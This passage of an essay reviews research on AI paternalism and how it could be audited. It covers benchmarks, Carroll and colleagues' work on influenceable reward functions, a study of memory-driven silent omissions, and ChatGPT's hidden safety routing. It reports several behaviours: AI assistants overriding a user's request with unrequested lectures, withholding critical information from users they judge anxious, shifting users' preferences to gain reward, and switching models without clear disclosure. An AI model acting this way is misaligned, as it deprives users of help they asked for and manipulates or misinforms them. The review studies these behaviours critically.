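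In these cases, the harm falls on someone other than the user. A parent asks for the medicine, but the baby takes it. Refusing the parent for the baby's sake is not paternalism towards the parent by Dworkin's definition. The off-switch game also doesn't fit the case well, because it assumes that the person who answers the question wants what is best for the person affected. The benchmark therefore gives good reasons for not deferring to a mistaken caregiver, but much weaker reasons for overruling someone like the café user about her own life.

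For 112 of the cases about older adults, Mishra and colleagues also had the patients ask for the worse option themselves. This raised the failure rate by 35 percentage points, compared with 33 when an adult child made the same request, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to respond to what the user wanted, largely regardless of who would bear the consequences.

A patient who turns down the recommended treatment may know something the guidelines don't account for, such as how much she would mind the side effects. Her daughter's insistence is weaker evidence of what the patient wants, so an adviser has more reason to ask about the patient's own wishes. When the caregiver wanted the worse option, the models asked about those wishes, or suggested checking them, in only 13% of the replies where the advice first became inappropriate and 18% of the final replies in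 conversations where it stayed appropriate.

The benchmark measured advice, so a model could have avoided all these failures without restricting what anyone did. A parent whose adviser keeps saying that the baby doesn't need the medicine can still seek another opinion. Mishra and colleagues told the models to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging what the caregiver wanted. In the children's cases where caregivers pressed for the worse option in one of five styles, this instruction reduced the failure rate from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 81% to 77% for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

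## Why are claims to know better hard to audit?

Mishra and colleagues could score medical advice because clinical guidelines gave their judge something to compare it with. No guideline states whether the café user should keep her job. Suppose she reads system C's four paragraphs and stays where she is, and a year later the company that runs C counts her among the people it has helped. An *audit* is a check by someone other than the system on whether such claims about users are true. The argument that an auditor will struggle here has five premises:

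1. The claimed benefit is a comparison with an outcome that did not happen for this user.
2. A company that thinks she is mistaken about her needs already expects her to protest, so her protest cannot count against its claim unless it stated its error model beforehand.
3. Her later approval is weak evidence, because the system may have changed what she approves of, and nobody asks the users who left.
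4. Many overrides are omissions, which users never see.
5. An outside auditor needs a standard for her good and meets the same ambiguity as the system, often without its data.

Each premise has exceptions, and these determine how much an auditor can still find out.

### The year that did not happen

The benefit of C's warning is the difference between how her year went and how it would have gone without the warning. An auditor can observe only the year she had. She is solvent, but her bank statements look the same whether the warning kept her out of a café that would have failed or one that would have been full by spring.

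Without observing her other year, the company could still estimate the warning's average benefit by sending it to a random half of similar users and comparing the two halves. But that average doesn't show how many users the warning helped or harmed. Suppose 70% of the warned users are solvent after a year, compared with 60% of the others. The warning may have saved 10% of users from insolvency and harmed nobody. It may also have saved 40% and made another 30% insolvent who would otherwise have been fine. Both possibilities fit the figures, so the experiment can show that warnings help on balance, but not that C knew what *this* user needed.

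The size of the benefit also depends on what the company compares the warning with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a claim about a system's influence needs a baseline, and they use what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For the café user, "nothing" could mean the five-line list, or no assistant at all. C's lecture might do better than system B's cheerful reply but worse than the list with a sixth line about savings, so a company that chooses its own baseline can choose one that makes the warning look more helpful.

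### A protest that the company expected

Suppose she answers C, "I asked for a list, and I've thought about the money." People who haven't grasped a risk often say this kind of thing, but so do people who have grasped it perfectly well. How far her protest should move an auditor depends on how often each group protests:

odds that C is right, after the protest = odds before × P(protest | C is right) / P(protest | C is wrong).

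Suppose the auditor starts with a 60% probability that C is right, which is odds of 1.5. If 50% of users who need the warning protest, and 90% of those who don't need it do, a protest lowers the odds to 0.83 and the probability to 45%. But if the company sees the protest and then explains that users in denial also protest 90% of the time, a protest is equally likely whether or not users need the warning. The probability then stays at 60%, however many users protest.

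If both groups protest equally often, they also accept the advice equally often, so a user's acceptance isn't evidence for C either. A company that dismisses complaints as denial therefore can't count the absence of complaints in its favour.

Still, some people really are in denial. A gambler's sister may predict that he will say he has everything under control, and she isn't wrong just because he says it. Her prediction deserves to be taken seriously because she made it before he spoke and could say what would change her mind. Similarly, before C writes to anyone, the company could record that C will treat a user as mistaken about money unless she has savings to cover six months of costs. If the café user replies that she has £30,000 and expects to spend £4,000 a month, C is wrong by its own rule. An auditor could also check whether users who fail the rule run out of money more often than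 those who pass it.

Recording an error model early isn't enough to make it testable. A claim like "Every user who objects is in denial" is no easier to test when it is written down in advance. The model also has to specify some objections that would count as evidence against the system's claim to know better.

### Approval from a changed person

The company contacts the café user a year later, and she says she is glad she listened. She may be sincere, but Carroll and colleagues explain why her answer could still mislead.

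AI researchers often describe a decision problem as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add "cognitive states", each written θ, which cover anything that affects how a person evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can score well under one θ and badly under another. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. They call the result a *dynamic reward* process. If no way of acting is best under every θ that the person could reach, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*.

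In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now scores the conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores more of them at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing them in all of H rounds gives

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

which is positive whenever H is above 2. A system that maximises Bob's reward at each moment will therefore convert him, and he will approve afterwards. Retraining the system on his new answers may not help, because the converted Bob asks for more. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states who can't return to the first. If her average reward in the long run is higher after the change than the best she could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead and maximises reward at each moment will change her.

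They then compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise.

| Definition | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any persuasion pays if she ends up grateful |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
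| Natural shifts | The people she would have become without the system | It cannot help her improve on that course, and some unwanted influence remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave the course of her preferences unchanged | Often almost nothing is allowed except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next moment only | Influence that pays off at once remains, and the system is less capable |
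| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that she could become | Often only inaction passes |

Relying on the person's original wishes isn't safe. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and he then hates it. If the assistant keeps serving his original wish, it will go on encouraging him however miserable he is. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because clickbait pleases people at once and disappoints them later.

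Carroll and colleagues propose a test called ParetoUD. A policy passes the first part if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. Steering the café user towards her job would fail if the café owner she might have become would rather C had kept quiet. Steering her towards the café could fail because the version of her who stayed in the job might object. A single line pointing out that she hasn't mentioned savings might satisfy both versions of her. Where no such action exists, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether to build the system at all.

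The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove that each definition can fail, not that products often fail this way. A good objection to distrusting approval whenever a person has changed is that teaching is supposed to change what people approve of. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence can be the whole point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The scores that describe Bob could also describe a boy who hated reading until someone made him practise. So it matters how the change came about. If the café user changed her mind because C showed her the accounts of three failed cafés, which she could check, her approval is decent evidence. It is much weaker evidence if she changed her mind after a year of daily conversations about how precious security is.

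A more ordinary problem is that approval figures can leave out the users who left. Suppose C lectures 1,000 people, 400 of them leave, and 480 of the 600 who stay say they are glad. The company can report 80% approval, but the figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. Those who left are not necessarily unhappy, since some may have opened successful cafés and stopped needing advice. An auditor could narrow the range by tracing them, if the company has kept a way to reach them and they are willing to answer.

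### Warnings that never appear

The café user at least saw C's lecture. Suppose instead that her assistant saved "prefers short answers" after her first message, and three months later she asks it whether the lease on the premises looks normal. It says yes without mentioning that the lease makes her personally liable for ten years' rent, and she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

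*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tests whether an assistant's memory of a user's preferences or personality affects how often its answers include critical points. It uses 100 everyday decisions in 25 areas. Each comes with saved facts about the user, a question that doesn't mention the risk, and a list of two or three critical points that a good answer should contain. In one case, a user with a portable generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator out of the rain. The question and the facts stay the same while the remembered preferences or personality change, so any consistent difference between answers comes from the memory.

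Cahyono tested four kinds of memory. One recorded the user's own statement that she preferred short, simple answers, and another described her as anxious and bad with numbers. The third was a conclusion the assistant drew from a remark in an unrelated chat, and the fourth was a preference it picked up from a web page the user had asked it to summarise. Two other AI models judged the answers. Cahyono counted a critical point as missing only if both judges marked it absent, and an omission as silent only if neither judge saw any sign that the answer had left something out.

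| Model | Missing a critical point, neutral memory | Missing a critical point, short answers preferred | Missing it silently, short answers preferred | Silent omissions, average of all four routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 22% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 17% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 59% | 49% |

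The models' overall scores differ by a factor of seven, and much of that gap comes from the web page. Gemini and DeepSeek saved the page's preference as the user's own every time. Gemini later missed a critical point in 93% of its answers, and DeepSeek in 84%. The page had no measurable effect on what GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 told users. When the user had stated the preference herself, 78% to 96% of each model's incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

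Most of the loss comes from answers being shorter. Across all the models, a remembered preference or trait made answers 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical point, but only 3 points more likely when answers were equally long. Someone who wants short answers has to accept that they contain less, but these answers could have been short without leaving out the critical point. With the web page's preference in memory, Gemini's answer to the generator question was "Under an eave or awning." With the short-answer preference in memory, its answer was 23 words long and still included the advice to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house.

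The objection also doesn't cover the anxious user, who never asked for less information. A memory describing the user as anxious clearly raised the rate of missing points for three of the five models, by 7 to 12 percentage points over a memory of equal length about irrelevant things. With the anxious description, between 61% and 78% of DeepSeek's reasoning traces contained a decision to leave out specific information because of the user, compared with 1% under neutral memory. This looks like paternalistic inference in the full sense, and the user would see only a pleasantly simple answer.

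Twenty of the decisions, such as which of two kinds of life insurance to buy, depended on the user's own priorities. The models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off when memory was neutral, but did so in 3% to 38% of cases when it included a saved preference for short answers. Telling the models to mention any omission made most gaps visible but restored much less of the missing content.

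Nobody has shown that these omissions hurt anyone. When GPT-6 Luna simulated the user and generated a plan in response to each answer, 20% to 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that already has information about carbon monoxide is a poor substitute for a person who lacks it. The omission rates also have limitations, since AI models wrote and checked the scenarios, Cahyono was the only human reviewer, the two judges often disagreed about whether an answer had disclosed a gap, and all five models were inexpensive.

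The study both illustrates and weakens the fourth premise. The café user can't see what her assistant left out, but an auditor can ask the same question with and without the saved preference and compare the answers. The auditor needs access to the assistant's memory and a list of what the assistant should have said. That list is easy to write for a question about generators and much harder for one about someone's career.

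### A different model answers

In September 2025, ChatGPT users encountered a partly hidden override of their choice of model. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they spend longer on the context and follow its safety rules more consistently.

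Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT's replies sometimes came from a model they had not chosen. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that many paying users were angry, that they could not turn the switching off, and that it wasn't very clear when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides". In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user describes a notice saying that GPT-5 had answered while the menu still showed GPT-4o. So users could detect at least some switches, but this user had to reconcile two conflicting labels.

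Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system that worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noticed that the scope had grown from "acute distress" to any sensitive or emotional topic. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* says it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch, and mentions lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT helped a teenager take his own life. OpenAI may therefore have been protecting itself as well as its users.

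A user in danger may well have been better off with the more careful model. But a café owner who mentions that she cried over her resignation letter might also be switched from the model she chose. She could find out by asking, but she would probably only think to ask if she already suspected a switch.

Several things have changed since then:

- On 3 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company began sending these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said now handled them as well as the reasoning model.
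- Later that month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) claimed that the update had reduced responses that fell short of the company's "desired behavior" by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* confirmed the rerouting from other models to "safer models".
- OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its version of 27 October, committed the company to further transparency when it adapts its models' behaviour in significant ways.
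- In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so users can no longer choose it there. In March, it released an update to reduce unnecessary caveats, citing users' feedback.

OpenAI's model release notes through May 2026 do not announce an end to the routing. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of later announcements, lists a 29 October 2026 revision of the Model Spec that added guidance on memory, personalisation and human agency.

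The improvement of 65% to 80% measures how closely replies match OpenAI's own standard. The company consulted more than 170 mental health experts, so the standard may be good. But the figure doesn't show how users fared afterwards, or how many of the people the system switched were merely sad.

### Whose standard does the auditor use?

An outside auditor could replace the company's standard with another, but would have to defend that one too. Suppose the auditor somehow knew how both of the café user's possible years would go. Keeping the job scores 8 out of 10 for security and 3 for independence, and the café scores 3 and 7. If w is the weight on security, keeping the job is better when

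8w + 3(1 − w) > 3w + 7(1 − w),

which means when w is above 4/9, or about 0.44. An auditor who weights the two equally sides with C, by 5.5 to 5. One who puts 40% of the weight on security sides with the user, by 5.4 to 5. They agree on every fact, and more facts of the same kind wouldn't bring them together.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't infer how much weight a person gives to her different goals from her behaviour without further assumptions. Even when they assume that the system already knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change, Carroll and colleagues find no definition of alignment that works in every case.

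Auditors also tend to know less than the company. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that might matter if a user seems likely to harm herself or someone else. A model writes the notes, and OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Both scores are high, but the second suggests that some notes contain mistakes, and the announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct them. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary replies worse, but also that users' ratings wouldn't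 reveal when one was in use.

The best answer to the fifth premise is that many audits don't need a complete theory of a good life. If the café would almost certainly have closed by March, leaving her with 1 for security and 2 for independence, keeping the job scores higher however the two are weighted. Carbon monoxide poisoning is bad by any reasonable standard. Where standards conflict, an auditor could use the one the user stated before receiving any advice. That wouldn't prove the standard right, but at least neither C nor the auditor would have chosen it for her.

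### Don't doctors and teachers know better too?

Doctors and teachers also claim to know what people need, and face the same difficulties. A doctor who prescribes tablets for high blood pressure can't show that this patient would otherwise have had a stroke. A teacher can't show that a grateful former pupil would have regretted an easier school. If the five premises made it unreasonable to trust C, they might seem to make it unreasonable to trust medicine and schooling too.

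The difference lies mostly in the arrangements around the professions.

| | Doctor | Teacher | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A competent adult can usually hear the risks and refuse | Adults choose to enrol; parents and the law decide for children | She accepted the terms of service, but refused this lecture in advance |
| Licensing | A regulator can stop a doctor from practising | Many school systems require qualifications | No professional register from which anyone could remove it |
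| Second opinion | Another doctor can examine her and read her records | Another examiner can mark the same paper | Another assistant can answer, but without C's notes and perhaps with similar biases |
| Visible outcomes | A fracture heals or it doesn't, though prevention is harder to see | A pupil learns to read or doesn't | She sees her savings, but not the café she never opened |

Consent matters most here, because a patient who can listen to her doctor and then decline the tablets doesn't have to verify that the doctor is right. C's sixth line about savings would resemble the doctor's recommendation. Sending a lecture in place of the list is closer to giving the patient a different medicine from the one she agreed to. The comparison is weaker for teachers of young children, who often overrule pupils without their consent, but we don't usually want software to treat adults that way.

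Licences and second opinions let someone other than the doctor look at the records and object, though they don't reveal what would have happened otherwise either. OpenAI works with a network of more than 250 physicians and has a council of experts on well-being, but it describes the council as advisory and remains responsible for the decisions. Doctors' advice can improve a product without giving its users the protections that patients have.

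Doctors too have withheld diagnoses from patients for the patients' own good, and those patients could not see the omission any more than Cahyono's imaginary users could. But an assistant is easier to check than a doctor in one respect. Cahyono collected 200 answers from each model under each main memory condition. Nobody could ask a doctor the same question 200 times, changing one line in the patient's notes, without the doctor remembering the earlier times.

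### Impossible or only costly

In cases like the café, an auditor cannot check the claim about an individual user, because nobody can observe how the user's year would have gone otherwise. The exceptions are cases where the mechanism is well understood. If a warning stops someone from running a generator in her garage, we can conclude that it helped her without a control group. Auditors can still check average benefits, but supplying the missing comparison is expensive.

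The lack of an agreed standard is also a permanent obstacle, but only where reasonable standards give different verdicts. The hardest part of the problem with later approval is one such case. If C has changed what the user values, and her earlier and later selves disagree about the result, an auditor could trace the users who left and record every conversation and still not know which self to believe. If her aims haven't changed, her approval is ordinary evidence, which the auditor can improve by spending more.

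Hidden omissions are hard but not impossible to find. An auditor needs the system's memory, its answers and a defensible list of what matters, and the company can supply the first two if it chooses.

Protest is a special case because the difficulty of accounting for it depends on when a company states its error model. The company can easily do this before it overrules anyone. If it waits until users complain, an auditor can never be sure that it didn't design the model to explain those complaints away, though the company can still test the model on new users.

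So the company could ask an auditor to check that warnings about savings make users like her less likely to run out of money, or that C doesn't hide risks from people it considers anxious. But the auditor could not confirm in the same way that C knew what she really needed when it sent four paragraphs instead of five lines.

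## Which methods of checking work, and how well?

An auditor can test the smaller claims C's developers rely on, even without knowing whether C was right about the café user. For example, the developers assume that the user would want the warning if she had thought about money for longer, and that users who get such warnings tend to do better. The easiest check is to ask users, though many need help to answer well.

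### Asking users what they want

Someone may ask for a feed of light-hearted humour without considering how much sarcasm they can stand. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this an *articulation gap* and try to close it by having an AI model interview the user. The interview covers what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and which features make a post welcome or unwelcome. The model also suggests cases the user may have overlooked. Another program then uses the resulting description to filter and rank real posts from the social network Bluesky.

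All 400 participants first described their ideal feed unaided. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to the interview or to a second attempt on their own, with written instructions similar to the interviewer's. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the feed built from their first description, and 23% were neutral. In the other group, preferences split almost evenly. This comparison suggests that the interviewer's questions helped beyond what extra time and good instructions could do. The interview helped most when the first description left out preferences particular to that person.

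Even so, among people who preferred one of the feeds, 38% preferred the one built without the interview. These preferences are also approval signals from an online study, so they don't show whether people would still want the feeds after a month. Popowski and colleagues describe users' first thoughts about a feed as vague and unstable, so the interviewer could supply preferences as well as uncover them. An auditor could test for this by randomly varying the examples the interviewer offers. If the feeds then differ systematically, some of the preferences probably come from the examples.

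*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks users about their preferences within the feed of YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short videos. A user writes preferences such as "more scientific fun facts", and Compass asks her when it is unsure whether a video fits. If she watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest that she add a preference for avoiding them. It then inserts and removes videos, and imitates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own algorithm recommends more of what she asked for. This adds her stated preferences to a record that would otherwise contain only her behaviour.

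Fifteen people took part in a ten-day comparison. Some used Compass, and the others used a version that left them to state their preferences and realign the feed on their own initiative.

| | With Compass | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements of preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

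People who had to remember the controls hardly used them, averaging 0.14 refinements, the equivalent of a single refinement among seven people. The two versions scored about the same for ease of use. In both groups, people watched the wanted videos roughly in proportion to how many appeared, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from a change in which videos appeared rather than from greater self-control.

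With so few people, the size of these gaps is uncertain. Compass had also suggested some of the preferences, which may have shifted its users' idea of what they wanted towards what it provided. A fairer test would record each person's wishes before the experiment and again some weeks after removing the extension.

### Predicting an answer before asking for it

A system that claims to know a user's mind should be able to predict what she will say. Medical researchers have tested this kind of prediction for decades, because relatives often have to speak for patients who can't. Under the standard of *substituted judgement*, a relative tries to make the decision the patient would have made.

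An unconscious patient can't say whether a relative has correctly judged which treatments she would want, so researchers test people who can still answer. A patient says which treatments she would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and her relative separately predicts her answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs and found that the predictions were right 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports 79% accuracy for decisions about the patient's current health but 58% for scenarios involving dementia.

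Relatives were no more accurate about patients' wishes when the patients had chosen them or had discussed those wishes with them. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a paper on older couples, such discussions seem only to make relatives less likely to say that they don't know. Companies face a similar risk when their assistants have had hundreds of conversations with a user, since familiarity may increase confidence without improving accuracy.

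*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that relatives do no better than chance. The review contradicts this if chance means tossing a coin, but a coin toss is a weak baseline. If 68% of patients wanted treatment, someone who predicted "yes" for everyone would also score 68%. An auditor should therefore compare the accuracy of any prediction method with the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer.

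A perfect score isn't a realistic standard either, because patients disagree with themselves. The same paper cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Suppose people repeat their answer to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, because each answer departs from their settled view by chance with probability e. Then

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.7,

so e is about 0.18. Even a relative who knew every patient's settled view would predict only about 82% of their answers.

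Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an algorithm that would predict a patient's choice from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that it would treat the patient as a member of a group. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed the P4, a language model trained further on material by or about the individual patient. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the team had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

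The closest result so far uses other methods. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained three models on survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third used more information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy. This is encouraging, but predicting a single yes-or-no decision is far from simulating someone's values.

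Giving a language model a few examples of someone's choices may not help it predict their other choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney and asked them to predict others. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose and 76% when they could also be undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information for better predictions, but the language models didn't use it reliably.

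Critics of the P4 raise several other objections:

- *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents a dilemma. Roughly, if there is good evidence of what this patient wanted, doctors can use it directly, and if there isn't, a model can't make up for its absence.
- *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often say too little about the preferences of marginalised patients, though it expects models based on a patient's own data to do much better.
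- *Patient preference predictors revisited* complains that existing models ignore timing, relationships and the setting in which doctors must decide.

The dilemma seems too simple. Evidence can be scattered over thousands of messages that no relative has time to read, and a model might find a pattern in them. Earp and colleagues propose to test whether it does by comparing predictors on people who can answer for themselves. They also report a suggestion that the model draft an advance directive (written instructions for future care) while the patient is well enough to correct it, which would avoid much of the difficulty.

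C's developers could run a test similar to the burn-in test, which checks an assistant's model before the assistant may disobey. Before the café user sees any evidence, C would record a prediction that she will want its warning after reading the accounts of three failed cafés. She would then read them and say whether she wants it. Repeating this with several hundred users would show how well C predicts informed preferences.

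*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Prediction tests like this one address only the factual question. If the company claims that the café user would still be wrong after reading the accounts, her answer can't settle whether the company is right.

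### Waiting for the outcome

A randomised trial with delayed outcomes can measure a feature's average effect without asking users to judge it. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran such a trial with 981 people, who used ChatGPT over four weeks and were randomly assigned to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end.

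That finding doesn't show that heavy use made anyone lonelier. A trial gives strong evidence only about what it randomises, and the researchers randomised the format and subject, not the amount of use. People who were already lonely may have talked for longer. Because everyone in the trial used the chatbot, it also can't show how they would have fared without one.

Luettgau and colleagues (2025) tested personal advice more directly and stated their result in the title, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, cite this study as a reason to measure what happens after a conversation. If people can follow advice and end up no better off, neither their ratings of the advice nor their willingness to act on it shows that it helped.

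Small benefits require large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the share of solvent users from p₁ to p₂ at the usual threshold of statistical significance, a company needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

users in each group. If C's warning raises the share from 60% to 70%, about 350 per group are enough. If it raises the share from 60% to 62%, the company needs about 9,300. Large providers have enough users, but many will not answer a survey a year later, and those who do may differ from the rest. By then the company may also have replaced the model it was testing. A trial is therefore most practical for advice whose effects appear within weeks, and least practical for decisions like opening a café, where C's mistakes would be most expensive.

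### Showing users what the system inferred

Companies could also show users the conclusions their systems draw about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *memory*, which records something the user said, from an *inference*, which goes beyond it. If a user asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave, the assistant can remember that she asked. It might also infer that she feels pressure to work while ill, which she never said.

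The researchers built a tool that extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history, draws inferences from them, and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users then rated 215 inferences about themselves for relevance, usefulness and intrusiveness, and said who should have access to them.

On the whole, participants were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Sometimes the inference was wrong or gave a distorted picture of them. Other times it was accurate, but they didn't want the system to have that information or thought it wasn't worth having. Some wanted inaccurate inferences corrected or deleted, while others were happy to keep accurate ones if fewer parties could use them. Even people with strong privacy concerns were generally comfortable with the AI company using the inferences, but they trusted advertisers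 and other companies' apps less.

This is good evidence that people can examine inferences about themselves without being overwhelmed. But the researchers' tool produced the inferences, and nobody compared them with whatever OpenAI's systems infer, so this isn't an audit of ChatGPT. A company could show users a harmless list of inferences while relying on others, so an auditor would need to confirm that the list matches what the assistant uses.

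Disclosure also works better for some errors than others. If C wrongly infers that a user has no savings, she can easily correct it. If C infers that she is in denial about money, she will probably reject this whether or not it's true. But the link to her messages would still help, because she and an auditor could see that C had based the inference on, say, two remarks about rent.

### Scripted tests of assistants

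Developers can test an assistant's behaviour without waiting for users to run into problems. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured how well 20 models support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting in their environment. They used 500 simulated messages for each of six dimensions.

| Dimension | The simulated user | A high-scoring assistant | Average score |
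|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asks for it | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromic numbers, above money | Accepts the value and helps | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph containing one falsehood | Points it out | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | Leaves the decision to the user | 38.7% |
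| Encourage Learning | Wants guidance without the answer | Guides the user towards the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as friend or financial adviser | Declines and explains its limits | 37.2% |

The models came from 2025 and earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at accepting unusual values, averaging 23.3% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. An overall score would hide this weakness. One possible reason for it is that training a model to look after users also encourages it to steer them towards conventional goals, which would be strong paternalism in Dworkin's terms.

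Some dimensions assume a position on whether to override users. The person in the fourth row asks for a decision and gives reasons for wanting one, such as stress, but an assistant that just obeys her loses points. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that current models know too little about her to decide well, and that she should remain the source of her own actions. This is reasonable, but it builds a view of what is good for users into the benchmark, and some users will want the opposite. The researchers admit this about clarifying questions, since an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer based on a guess.

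GPT-4.1 wrote the messages and selected the better ones, and o3 marked the replies, deducting points from ten for faults on a list. Both models were also among the 20 tested. The researchers checked the marking using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Agreement between pairs of AI judges ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. In a separate study, 468 people assessed 900 replies, and o3's agreement with their average score was 0.58. Individual people agreed less well with the average of the others, at 0.32.

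So o3 predicted the average human judgement better than a typical participant did. This supports using o3 to apply the list of faults, but it doesn't support the choice of faults. Agreement with people was uneven, at 0.72 for deferring decisions and only 0.29 for encouraging learning. Even AI judges disagreed about what counted as helping someone continue to learn.

Scripted tests are easy to repeat after each update, so they are good for catching sudden changes. But a good score may depend on details of the script. The model that was best at asking questions, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored lower after almost any addition to the message, including a request to be a helpful assistant. Simulated users also never live with the advice, so a test can show whether an assistant left a decision to the user, but not whether the user was better off as a result.

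### Legal access to feeds and data

An outsider can run scripted tests on any public assistant, but most of the other checks need the company's cooperation. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires some cooperation from platforms:

- Article 27 makes them explain in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them.
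- Article 38 makes the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling.
- Article 40 lets approved researchers request data from these large services to study risks to society.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data as the law requires.

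These rules address the auditor's lack of data more than the lack of a standard. An explanation of the main criteria helps an auditor decide what to test, but even an accurate one can omit the weights that determine what people see. A feed without profiling lets users avoid a platform's inferences about them, but it might show the most popular or latest posts, which aren't necessarily what they would choose on reflection. With access to data, researchers could run studies like Epstein and colleagues' audit of X without recruiting every participant through a browser extension. The rules were written for services that recommend content to the public and fit private conversations with an assistant less easily, so most of them might not apply to C.

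### Proposals to train for well-being

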